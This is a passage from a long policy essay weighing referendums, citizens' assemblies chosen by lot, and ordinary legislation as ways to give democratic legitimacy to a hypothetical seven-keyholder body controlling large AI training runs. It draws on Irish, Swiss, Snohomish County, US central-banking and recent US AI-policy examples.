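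The most explicit proposal for a referendum on AI is of this riskier kind. In March 2025 Virág Blazsek, a law lecturer at the University of Leeds, sent evidence to a UK parliamentary committee examining AI in financial services. Blazsek (2025), in *Written Evidence by Dr Virág Blazsek (AIFS0014) to the UK Parliament*, argued that regulators cannot design good rules until fundamental questions about AI are settled, since different answers lead to different rules, and that the country should therefore hold a referendum on those questions, in line with "the principle of democratic authorisation". The university's summary, *Dr Virág Blazsek addresses AI in financial services in Parliamentary inquiry*, adds that the vote should come before the UK takes further steps, and notes that a referendum would be unusual there.

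Blazsek's point about mandates is fair. AI will affect hospitals, courts and jobs as well as banks, and few voters have ever had a direct say on it. The weakness is the timing, because a vote held before anybody has drafted a scheme can show that the public wants limits but cannot approve a particular body, its keyholders or its powers. The UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU had this problem. Voters chose to leave, and Parliament then argued for more than three years about the terms.

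### What a yes can settle

Critics object that even a vote on a finished scheme cannot settle thresholds and appointments. They have a point, because a single yes-or-no vote may not show what voters think of each part. Suppose that 70% of voters want very large training runs to need permission, 70% accept the proposed keyholders and 70% accept the keyholders' power to reset the threshold. If those opinions are unrelated, only 34% accept all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If everyone who dislikes any part votes no, the scheme loses by almost two to one although each part is popular. If people who dislike the keyholders vote yes anyway because they want limits, the scheme may win easily, and the government will claim a mandate for the keyholders even though some yes voters disliked them.

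*Amending and Extending Referendum Ballots* discusses the drawbacks of ballots that offer one proposal and no way to amend it, and reviews alternatives. For example, a government could ask voters about the keyholders separately from the limits those keyholders would enforce. It would then need a plan in case voters approved the limits but rejected the keyholders.

Supporters of referendums reply that voters do not have to set the numbers and can instead approve a limited mandate, as shareholders approve a company's purposes without running it. The Irish ballot on the patent court would have worked roughly this way. According to Dáil Éireann's *Statement for Information of Voters in relation to the Forty-First Amendment* (2024), voters would have decided whether Ireland may ratify one agreement, which the amendment identifies by place and date (Brussels, 19 February 2013). A ballot on the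 seven keyholders could likewise approve a treaty that fixed how states appoint them, how long they serve and what they may control.

However, a second sentence in the Irish amendment would have stopped the constitution from invalidating measures that the new court's institutions adopted under the agreement. If an AI treaty included the same sentence, it would protect the keyholders' decisions from constitutional challenge, and most voters would probably not notice. The Irish Times' *Beware of ‘wishful thinking’ in referendum wordings, says judge* (2026) reports a judge's view that referendums give people "ownership" of the constitution but that the wording matters a great deal.

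Numerical limits on how far keyholders may lower the threshold would become outdated, just as a fixed threshold does. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite, keyholders who may lower the threshold to a tenth of its original level would reach that limit in about two years. To last ten years, the mandate would have to let them lower it almost 60,000-fold. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, that would cover calculations that a single H100 chip could finish in about five hours. Few people who voted to restrain the largest AI companies would think they had agreed to restrict calculations that small.

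The alternative is to limit the body by its purpose, as the Irish judges did in 1987. Keyholders could lower the threshold as often as they needed to keep the same dangerous systems under control, but would need a new referendum before they could license research or decide what a chatbot may discuss. This seems the better design, but judges would have to decide when the keyholders had gone beyond what voters approved, and somebody would have to bring the case. Irish voters got a say on foreign policy because one economist sued and won by one judge's vote.

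## The case for a citizens' assembly chosen by lot

The Irish government thought seven weeks was too little time for voters to discuss a patent court. A citizens' assembly avoids this problem by asking a few dozen people to give up several weekends. *AI governance*, by DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, argues for using them on AI. It reports that the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 assemblies by November 2021.

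### From the letter to the reply

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran an assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, balanced by age and sex. Of the people who were sent letters, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and free to attend for four days, or about one for every 40 letters.

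Volunteers are unrepresentative. In the Swiss case, 49.2% of them had a higher education, compared with 44.0% of everyone who answered, and 6.8% placed themselves on the political right, compared with 11.2%. A plain draw would reproduce these differences in the assembly, so organisers usually stratify it. In the simplest version, they give each group seats in proportion to its share of the population, then draw names within each group. The following invented example fills 40 seats from 200 volunteers.

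| Group | Share of population | Volunteers | Average seats in a plain draw | Seats in a stratified draw | A volunteer's chance in the stratified draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, degree | 20% | 60 | 12 | 8 | 13% |
| Under 45, no degree | 25% | 20 | 4 | 10 | 50% |
| 45 or over, degree | 15% | 70 | 14 | 6 | 9% |
| 45 or over, no degree | 40% | 50 | 10 | 16 | 32% |

A plain draw from the volunteers would give graduates 26 of the 40 seats on average, although they are 35% of this population. Stratifying the draw reduces that to 14, but volunteers no longer have equal chances. A young volunteer without a degree is almost six times as likely to get a seat as an older graduate.

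Real draws balance more traits than this. Four age bands, two sexes, three levels of education and three political groupings already make 72 combinations, more than there are seats. The Swiss organisers therefore set a target for each trait separately and adjusted every volunteer's chance to come as close as possible to all the targets at once. Graduates got 37.5% of the seats, and people on the political right got 8.1%, still short of their share of the survey.

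A lottery cannot balance a trait that the organisers did not measure. If people who worry about AI volunteer more readily in every age group and at every level of education, the assembly will be more worried than the country. The Swiss members were also keen voters, and people who don't vote probably ignore letters from universities too. Even with a perfect draw, about one in eight assemblies of 40 would include nobody who held a view shared by one person in twenty.

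On their first day in Lausanne, the members agreed on rules for discussion and heard Marcel Salathé, an EPFL professor, explain how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. They also talked with two members of parliament from different parties. Facilitators ran the small groups and were there to stop confident speakers from taking over. On the second day, after more expert talks, the members voted on which issues mattered most and grouped them into eight clusters. They cut these to five on the third day. On the fourth, they drafted proposals, voted where they had too many, and corrected the final wording together on a large screen.

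An authority that commissions an assembly often promises in advance to respond to each recommendation in its report and give reasons for any it rejects. The recommendations aren't binding, but the promise makes them harder to ignore.

### Why a lottery

Members of an assembly chosen by lot are harder for a company to influence than senators. The company knows the names of all 100 senators and can support their campaigns for years, but it cannot know whom a lottery will pick. Those picked have no campaign to fund or seat to defend, and they soon go home. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, makes this argument in an interview for Denizen's *Citizens assemblies*. The protection is strongest when members serve briefly, and it does not cover the people who choose the speakers and write the question, whose names a lobbyist can find out at the start.

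The other claim is that assembly members know more than voters do. In a national referendum, one vote has almost no chance of changing the result, so a busy person has little reason to study compute thresholds. The economist Anthony Downs called this rational ignorance in 1957. In an assembly of 40, one vote can easily matter, and members also have to defend their opinions to people at the same table. Polls give respondents no such reason to learn. The lawyer Kevin Frazier writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026), the introduction to an interview with the Taiwanese politician Audrey Tang, that polls give only a broad indication of what the public thinks of different proposals.

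DemocracyNext adds that deliberation might slow decisions about AI just enough to make them legitimate and safe. This is attractive when the decision is whether to permit something new, but much less so when a dangerous activity continues until someone decides to stop it.

### Two assemblies on AI

The Swiss members produced 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, lasting public funding for research, an independent body to audit ethical conduct, and a levy on providers whose AI permanently eliminates jobs. Artists would get a label certifying that a human made their work. None of the proposals concerned control of computing power, although Salathé's lecture had covered it. The closest they came was in the preamble, where they asked for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

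The survey that preceded the assembly gives less support to an international scheme. Of the 734 respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, but only 7% thought international organisations should have the main responsibility for governing it. Another 31% chose the Swiss government, and 27% did not know. About nine in ten people who got the letter did not reply, so these figures are rough.

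The assembly had no power. A university organised it, and the EPFL AI Center describes the results as a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political reflection. In a closing questionnaire, 39 members gave the EPFL team an average of 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. They also had a better opinion of AI at the end than at the start. Perhaps this was because they had learned more about it, but the host was an AI research centre whose professor gave the opening lecture, and nobody ran a second assembly with different speakers to see whether its members' opinions would change in the same way.

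Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held an assembly for a more practical reason. According to Sanford (2026) in *The Newsfeed*, reporters for two public broadcasters had found local governments in Washington State using AI without clear policies, and their articles helped prompt the county's experiment. The residents met over three weekends in May and June 2026. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 40 people began the work, while Sanford and KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) both put the number at 29, which may mean that some dropped out. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they considered more than 50 recommendations and approved 35 with strong consensus, after a combined total of over 1,000 hours of work. That is about 25 to 35 hours each, far more than almost any voter spends on a ballot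 question.

The assembly members were asked to advise the county council on its own use of AI. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, they recommended regular independent checks for errors and bias, pilot projects before any wide rollout, and training for county staff. They discussed data centres because of their environmental footprint, which is a separate issue from who may use the chips inside them.

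Snohomish members had more influence than the Swiss because a council had asked for their advice. Councillors told KNKX that they would take the recommendations seriously and consider turning them into law, though they did not have to. HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, an editorial supporting the assembly, treated the county's usual public meetings, comments and hearings as the final check.

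The two assemblies spent their time on how offices, workers and schools should adapt to AI. No one has tested whether people chosen by lot could work through questions about emergency powers and cryptographic keys.

### A consultation in three tiers

Proposals for AI go much further than these experiments. In June 2023 the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Tang, who was then Taiwan's digital minister, made an early case for governing AI with randomly chosen citizens. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, they pointed to older traditions of public participation, from Swiss open-air assemblies to participatory budgeting in Brazil. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed several ways to consult people around the world, including a network of local discussions with a shared format. Another was an expert body that would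 pay existing assemblies to take up AI, so that a standing assembly on climate change could look at AI's environmental effects. Connected by Data is now interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build community assemblies into international AI governance.

Given a few years, Landemore would hold in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible and finish with a global citizens' assembly. Because there may not be that much time, her current plan, set out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), has three tiers that move at different speeds.

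The fastest tier would use AI chatbots, which already reach about a billion people a month on the largest platforms, to ask users what AI should do, what it must never do and who should govern it. Within months, the models would condense the answers into a short interim draft and show where regions disagree. In the next tier, people would discuss the draft with each other online, helped by AI facilitators, and could replace parts of it. The slowest tier would consist of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, followed by a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace everything before it. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the global assembly.

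She acknowledges weaknesses in the chatbot stage, including that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. She also cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 leading models with opinion surveys from 88 countries, in which the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and tended to flatten moral differences. Using several models would leave a record of where their answers differ, but a few companies would still control them all. She responds to the sampling problem by pointing out that men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions, and later generations corrected them instead of voiding them. That is true, but the corrections took a very long time, and this plan is supposed to be attractive because it is fast.

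The finished document would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades, and thinks governments that refuse to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips. Those penalties would work on most countries but would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

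### A council that chooses constitutions

The most concrete American proposal, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), would have a council of 100 randomly selected citizens choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values AI models should follow. AI companies currently write these for their own models. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Other companies could ignore the council, although Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, expects few to give up such lucrative business.

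Council members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose from constitutions submitted by AI companies, universities and non-profit groups, and any public submission with 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would help compile the briefing, analyse the proposed constitutions and test how models behaved under each one. The center could recall the council if a new capability made a constitution inadequate. Later councils could keep, amend or replace what they inherited.

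This is real power, which neither the Swiss nor the Snohomish members had. It also weakens the protection against lobbying. A company would have two years to get to know 100 people whose choice affected its federal contracts, and it could offer them jobs afterwards. The federal agency would also have considerable influence, since it would shape what members learned and when they reconvened.

Frazier's council would have no say over computing power, and the article's wider argument counts somewhat against compute thresholds. Frazier wants lawmakers to regulate what models do instead of technical attributes such as their number of parameters, and much the same objection applies to the size of a training run. Supporters of thresholds would answer that they need something to measure before the model exists.

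### A witness for the stag hunt

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access to their systems. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) uses a parable from Rousseau to argue that this would not be enough to slow the race. A party of hunters can bring down a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. All of them prefer the stag, and a hunter takes the hare only after losing faith in the others. The paper compares the stag to a safe, shared slowdown and the hare to a temporary lead.

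An example with invented numbers shows how fragile this is. Suppose each of four companies values a joint slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while anyone else races at 0. A company should then slow down only if it puts the chance that all three others will do the same above 75%. If it is 90% sure of each of them, that chance is 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so it races, even though all four would prefer a joint slowdown and mostly trust each other. If inspections raised its confidence in each rival to 95%, the chance would rise to 86% and it would slow down.

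Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion, and that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The promised evaluators are a start on verification, but a rival company or government has little reason to trust inspectors who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own definitions of danger. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents "humanity's diversity" and is independent of both companies and governments. Such an assembly could, for instance, set the risk thresholds and hear the evaluators report in public.

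This argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If only the payoff for racing while the others hold back changed, to 5, a company would do better by racing whatever its rivals did. The race would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which no observer can solve. Landemore and Tang say that the races between companies and between governments are both usually wrongly described as prisoner's dilemmas. They may be right about companies whose chief executives have publicly asked for a slower pace. I am less confident about Washington and Beijing, because a government that expected lasting military dominance from winning, and thought the danger small, would have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, locks on chips would do more than a trusted observer could.

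Tang also seems to see a need for firmer rules. A week before the essay, Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, noted that companies gave up the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer only after the Montreal Protocol set an end date. Two days before the essay, in a Japanese television interview recorded in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang wanted the computing power for the least understood kinds of AI to go to uses known to be safe, such as translation. Somebody would need authority over the chips to redirect them, which again raises the question of who would hold that authority.

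### What to ask an assembly about the keyholders

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on an online forum, Xiyue (2026) argues that it would be a mistake to give one assembly four different tasks. Assemblies are well suited to setting values, including how much risk a society will accept, and to reviewing later whether institutions behaved legitimately. They are badly placed to investigate technical incidents, which takes speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials have to act at once, but an assembly could decide in advance what they may and may not do.

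An assembly would meet before the invented seven-keyholder scheme began. It could recommend whether the keyholders should guard only against catastrophes or also against mass unemployment, and whether judges or governments should hold the keys.

If inspectors found a training run much larger than its developer had declared, engineers would need to find out within hours whether the cause was a faulty meter, a careless operator or a thief. Meanwhile, the keyholders would have to stay within limits set by the earlier assembly. Those limits might let them freeze one data centre for 72 hours but not a whole country's chips, or lower the compute threshold by no more than a factor of ten. An assembly could also debate whether emergency changes should be limited to 30 days, as in MIRI's draft treaty. A year later, a new group of citizens chosen by lot would review the record and judge whether the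 keyholders had kept to the rules.

The division is sensible but has two weak points. People have to imagine emergencies in order to write rules for them, so a limit that looked generous in advance might prevent the only response that works. Secrecy also affects the review, which makes it harder than Xiyue allows. To judge a refusal, members may need to know what the refused model could have done, and security vetting would exclude some of the people the lottery picked. A redacted summary would avoid that, but its writers might steer the verdict.

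### Must everyone else defer?

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a problem that a better lottery would not remove. Supporters say that an assembly mirrors the public and that its members learn and change their minds. But members who have changed their minds no longer think what the public thinks. The rest of the public is then asked to accept a conclusion without having gone through the reasoning behind it, and if the assembly's decision is binding, Lafont argues, they have to defer blindly.

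Lafont points out that assembly members usually still disagree at the end, which weakens the argument that they reached the view anyone would have reached with the same evidence. If 28 of 40 vote for the keyholders' emergency powers, a citizen watching from home cannot tell whether she would have joined the 28 or the 12. She also cannot remove members who got it wrong, whereas she can vote against a senator.

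Defenders of assemblies reply that most people already defer to legislators, judges and regulators whose reasoning they never follow, and that an equal chance of selection is a fair way to share power. The political scientists Mark Warren and John Gastil argued in 2015 that trust in an assembly need not be blind. A citizen can check who took part, which experts spoke and whether anyone had a stake in the outcome, and then treat the verdict like advice from a well-informed friend. These checks work best when the evidence is public, but evidence about the most dangerous AI systems may not be.

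The stronger reply to Lafont's objection is to leave the final decision to someone other than the assembly. Lafont welcomes assemblies that challenge official policy or alert the public to something it has missed, because these let everyone else make up their own minds. Landemore would combine national assemblies with referendums where possible. Frazier's council, by contrast, would decide for everybody which constitutions qualify a model for federal use, so Lafont's objection applies to it, softened only by companies' freedom to decline the contracts.

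Another criticism is that assemblies are too temporary to sustain an institution. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on lotteries and deliberation, and should look at the lasting publics through which people act together. The seven keyholders would need defenders if a hostile government came to power. Parties, unions and campaign groups would still have members, money and votes to defend them with, while forty people who had spent a few weekends together some years earlier could do little more than write to the newspapers.

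## The case for creating the body by ordinary law, without a special vote

People who favour setting up a compute control scheme by ordinary law argue that an expert body earns its authority through a clear statute, narrow aims and a good record, and that a founding vote would add little. Legislatures set up most expert regulators by ordinary law, and companies generally obey them. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration this way in 1958, without a referendum or citizens' assembly, and in March 2019 the agency grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the United States.

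### Why legislators give power away

Legislators delegate partly to save time and partly to avoid blame. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argues that their lack of expertise explains less than it seems to, because they write very detailed tax laws and can hire experts when they need them. He thinks they now delegate mainly to make their promises credible. A democratic government is temporary and cannot bind the next one, so people who have to rely on its promises have good reason to doubt them.

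A water company, for example, cannot move its pipes once it has laid them, so politicians can win votes by forcing its prices below cost. Companies that foresee this build too little. Between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions, and some economic historians think they did so to stop cities from imposing rules that would scare off investors.

With AI, governments would be tempted to relax the rules. A government might sincerely promise to refuse dangerous training runs, then change its mind when a domestic company is about to overtake a foreign rival and an election is six months away. The promise is easier to believe if the keyholders don't face election. Majone makes a similar point about pollution. When countries agree to fine polluters but each enforces the rule at home, every regulator has a motive to be lenient with domestic firms, so giving enforcement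 to the European Commission makes strict rules more credible. This is an argument for seven keyholders from different places over a single national office.

Majone accepts that unelected regulators raise a problem of legitimacy, but he would solve it by holding them more strictly to account without reducing their independence. In other work he argues that elected majorities, not regulators, should make decisions that are mainly about moving money from one group to another.

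Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist at Princeton, has defended the European Union on related grounds against the charge that it has a "democratic deficit". He finds its institutions fairly normal when compared with national governments as they really work, where voters have little time for most issues and lobbyists are busy. The EU's most independent bodies run monetary policy, judge legal disputes and apply technical rules, jobs that most national democracies also give to unelected officials. The matters voters care about most, such as taxes, pensions, health care and schools, stay mainly with national governments. After the French and Dutch votes of 2005, Moravcsik argued that asking people to vote on institutions they rarely think about does not make them better informed and lets other grievances decide the result.

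Moravcsik's defence fits the Unified Patent Court better than it fits a compute control scheme. AI already worries a lot of people, and stopping the largest companies from training models is not routine administration. His critics also object that the EU has no real contest over its leaders and policies. People who dislike a policy have nobody to vote out, so they turn against the institution itself, and keyholders would face the same risk.

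### Tucker's conditions, one at a time

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, supports independent agencies but thinks legislatures have created too many of them. In a lecture on his book *Unelected Power* (2018), Tucker explains that voters can separate their opinion of a government from their opinion of the system because they can sack the government. They cannot sack a regulator, so its failures may damage trust in the system. The economist Luigi Zingales agrees that experts will inevitably make mistakes and then lose legitimacy, unless elected politicians have given them an objective that others can monitor.

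Tucker does not think expertise alone justifies independence either, because an expert body could give public advice and leave the decision to a politician. He would allow independence only after wide public debate, and only if a proposal meets seven conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints from his book. The seven keyholders meet some of these conditions better than others.

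Legislators can specify the goal in terms of FLOP, since inspectors can check whether a training run above the threshold had five signatures. But a run's size is only a proxy for its danger. The purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, and a year without a catastrophe could mean that the keyholders prevented one or that there was never any danger.

**Stable public preferences about a serious social cost.** The cost is extremely serious, but it is unclear whether preferences are stable, because most people had not thought about frontier AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By contrast, central banks rely on a public dislike of inflation that formed over decades of bad experience.

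**A problem of keeping promises.** This is the condition the scheme meets most easily, for the reasons Majone gives.

Of the tools the agency might use, inspections of data centres would probably work, but locks that need several signatures do not yet exist even as prototypes. There are experts outside the agency, but many of the best informed work for companies that would be applying to it for permission.

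The scheme fails the condition that it should involve no big choices about values, about who gains and loses, or about the balance of political power. Each decision about a very large run involves some judgement of how much danger to accept for the sake of new medicines, profits or military advantage. Two keyholders could agree that a run has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about signing, and more expertise would not settle the disagreement. Their refusals would also help to decide which companies and countries lead in AI.

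**A legislature able to oversee the agency.** Tucker complains that bank supervisors cannot publish the state of a bank for fear of causing a run, so legislators cannot judge the supervisors until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime. Keyholders could use the same excuse to keep information about dangerous models secret. If seven countries each appointed one keyholder, each legislature could question only its own, and the other six could outvote that keyholder.

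**Officials need enough public esteem to keep them loyal to the goal.** Judges and central bankers have professions that watch them and reputations to lose. A keyholder who refuses a run would get immediate complaints from the company and little credit, because nobody sees a disaster that did not happen. Esteem might come with time, as it did for nuclear inspectors, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2005.

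The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of the book, calls Tucker's criteria demanding, and few existing agencies would meet all of them. He attributes some failures to bad design, which legislators can fix. Others come from the nature of the job, in which case elected politicians should keep it. Whichever kind of failure applies to the keyholders, the choice about risk is the hardest part to fix.

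### What a statute could do about risk

Tucker's treatment of financial stability suggests one answer. Politicians would decide, or at least approve, how severe a shock the financial system must be able to survive, and the agency would choose the tools to meet that standard. Legislators could similarly decide how much AI risk the country will accept and leave the keyholders to apply the limit.

Suppose a legislature capped the combined risk of catastrophe from all licensed training runs at one in 10,000 per year. With 20 runs a year, each could carry a risk of about one in 200,000. Over 50 years, the total risk could reach 0.5%. If legislators set the cap at one in 1,000 per year instead, the total could reach nearly 5%. Parties could argue about those two limits in an election, and voters could understand the difference.

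Nobody can measure the risk of a training run with anything like this precision. If one evaluator estimates one in 100 and another one in a million, the keyholders must decide whom to believe, and they again face the choice about values, though it now looks like a technical one. American nuclear law has a similar problem. Congress required "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and in 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses reactors, adopted its own safety goals.

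Legislators could make a more modest choice that does not depend on exact estimates, by deciding what keyholders must do when tests are inconclusive. They could require keyholders to refuse a run unless tests rule out every dangerous ability on a list, or to permit it unless tests find one. The second rule is much friendlier to developers, although keyholders would look at the same evidence under both. Since tests can only be run on a model that exists, either rule would have to rely on tests of earlier models and of checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. A statute could also forbid keyholders to consider a company's profits or a country's lead, and leave any tax on licensed runs to the legislature.

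Some of Tucker's design rules are easier to satisfy. The keyholders already have equal votes, as he recommends. A legislature would need to add long, staggered terms and a rule that no single politician can appoint a majority. The keyholders could not create crimes or impose ruinous fines. They would publish how they intended to use their discretion, with enough data for outsiders to compare their forecasts with what happened. For example, if they allowed a training run because they expected the model to be harmless, researchers could later check what it could do.

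Tucker's rules for emergencies conflict with MIRI's plans. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the Director-General's 30-day emergency powers also cover the boundaries of restricted research. Lowering a threshold in an emergency might fall within powers that legislators foresaw, but bringing a new field of research under control looks more like extending the agency's powers, a decision Tucker reserves for the legislature or the elected executive.

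Supporters of a special vote might say that this concedes their point, because the most important choices still need public consent. Tucker would agree that consent is needed, but not that it requires a special vote. He argues in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* (The Regulatory Review, 2018) that only politics can settle what counts as a political question, so an independent agency needs careful public debate before it starts. In his scheme, legislators hold that debate and remain accountable for the result.

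### Two banks that lost their charters

An institution created by statute can lose its legal authority despite a good record, as the First Bank of the United States did. Congress chartered the bank in 1791 for 20 years. It held the government's deposits, lent the government money and restrained state banks by presenting their notes for payment in coin. Thomas Jefferson and James Madison believed that Congress had no power to create it. When the charter came up for renewal in 1811, opponents again argued that it was unconstitutional, and state banks wanted to be rid of a competitor. Critics also complained that foreigners owned about 70% of the shares, although foreign shareholders could not vote. The House of Representatives shelved the renewal by 65 votes to 64. The Senate tied, and Vice President George Clinton voted against the bank.

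The United States then fought the War of 1812 without a national bank and had great trouble paying for it. Madison, by then president, signed a 20-year charter for the Second Bank of the United States in 1816. The Supreme Court ruled the bank constitutional in 1819. The bank was badly run at first, but under Nicholas Biddle, who became its president in 1823, it gave the country a fairly stable currency.

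Biddle applied for renewal in 1832, four years early. Henry Clay, who was running for president against Andrew Jackson, had encouraged him, expecting that Jackson would not dare veto the bill just before an election. Congress passed it, by 28 to 20 in the Senate and 107 to 85 in the House. Jackson vetoed it in July and attacked the bank as a monopoly that enriched foreigners and a few hundred wealthy Americans. The Senate fell well short of the two thirds needed to override him.

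Jackson won the election easily and treated his victory as a verdict on the bank. It is hard to know how many voters meant it as one, since he was already popular for other reasons. In 1833 he dismissed a Treasury secretary who refused to stop depositing government money in the bank. Biddle responded by cutting back loans, which hurt businesses and seemed to confirm that the bank had too much power. Its federal charter ran out in 1836, and the country had no central bank for the next 77 years.

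A compute agency could repeat several of these mistakes. Private shareholders owned four fifths of the Second Bank and chose 20 of its 25 directors, so Jackson's charge of capture was plausible even to people who valued the bank's work. Keyholders chosen by AI companies would invite the same charge. The bank's charter also had an expiry date, so opponents could close the bank by blocking a renewal bill instead of passing a repeal. Legislators who want regular review of a compute agency could require hearings and a vote on its powers every few years, but let the agency continue if the vote fails.

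### The Federal Reserve

Congress created the Federal Reserve, the current American central bank, with an ordinary statute in December 1913. The House passed it 298 to 60 and the Senate 43 to 25, and Woodrow Wilson signed it the day the Senate voted. The United States has never held a referendum on its central bank, though other countries have held them on theirs.

The new Federal Reserve System had twelve regional banks, which calmed fears of control from Wall Street or Washington, and a board in the capital that the president appointed. The regional banks had 20-year charters, but Congress removed the limit in 1927, when the economy was doing well. Otherwise the charters would have expired in 1934, after thousands of banks had failed and many people blamed the Federal Reserve. It is unclear whether the system would have survived a vote on renewal.

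Congress has kept changing the Federal Reserve instead of abolishing it. In 1935 it took the Treasury secretary off the board, and in 1977 it added the goals of maximum employment and stable prices. After the financial crisis of 2008, it barred emergency loans to rescue a single failing company. Majone and Tucker recommend something close to this, with legislators setting an agency's terms and correcting them after it has acted. But the Federal Reserve is one success among many agencies, and its independence grew partly from habit and from a 1951 agreement with the Treasury that no statute required.

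The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a newer financial agency, has been less secure. Congress created it in 2010 and gave it unusual independence over its budget. Tucker considers it an example of delegating too much, because consumer protection divides the parties. Money and Banking notes that the 2016 election brought sharp changes, and that the president's budget director took over as acting head. In 2025 Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half. The bureau still exists, but its history shows that opponents can weaken an agency without repealing the law that created it.

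American keyholders might also lack job security. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of two federal labour boards out of office while they challenged their dismissal. The court added that the Federal Reserve was different, partly because it followed in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States. An AI agency would have no comparable history.

### Bodies that presidents created alone

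The United States has not yet established its main AI bodies by statute. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and shifted its work towards standards and national security. Congress had not established the center by law, but in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Committee approval is an early step, and by that September members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

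Putting existing programmes into law can also involve a trade-off. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal that would do so while letting the federal government override state AI laws for three years. Someone who wants a permanent federal center but also likes their own state's rules would have to choose.

Executive policy on military AI has changed just as easily. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that cancelled Biden's framework for AI in national security and told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models "without delay" (The Next Web, *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*). Biden had issued the framework on his own authority, so Trump could end it without a vote.

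On 4 October 2026, a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. Its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, the president's former chief adviser on AI (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for, so the report is due at the start of February 2027.

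The task force has no licensing powers, and the president can dissolve it at any time. It is not independent either, since its members serve in or advise the government whose promises Majone would want to make credible, but that suits an advisory body. If it recommends licences for the largest training runs, Congress would have to pass a law to create a licensing body that a later president could not abolish alone.

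## Whether a popular vote makes an institution last

A later Congress could still repeal such a law, and supporters of referendums think a popular vote would protect a licensing body better. The vote might persuade opponents to accept the result, or it might leave them as hostile as before but make politicians afraid to overrule the electorate. Experiments can test whether a vote persuades opponents. The best evidence on whether it deters politicians is what happened over the following decades to institutions that voters approved.

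### Experiments on losing

Researchers in Sweden gave high school classes the equivalent of about $290 each, on average, to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. They randomly assigned some classes to vote and others to have representatives or an expert choose for them. Afterwards, the pupils reported how willing they were to accept the decision.

These classes supplied nine of the 28 experiments in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016). In the others, participants read about an imagined decision, such as a local ban on religious symbols in schools. Three of the four researchers, Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson, had earlier been more hopeful about direct votes. In *Which Decision-Making Arrangements Generate the Strongest Legitimacy Beliefs?* (2012), they concluded from a field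 experiment that personal involvement was the main reason people saw a decision as legitimate.

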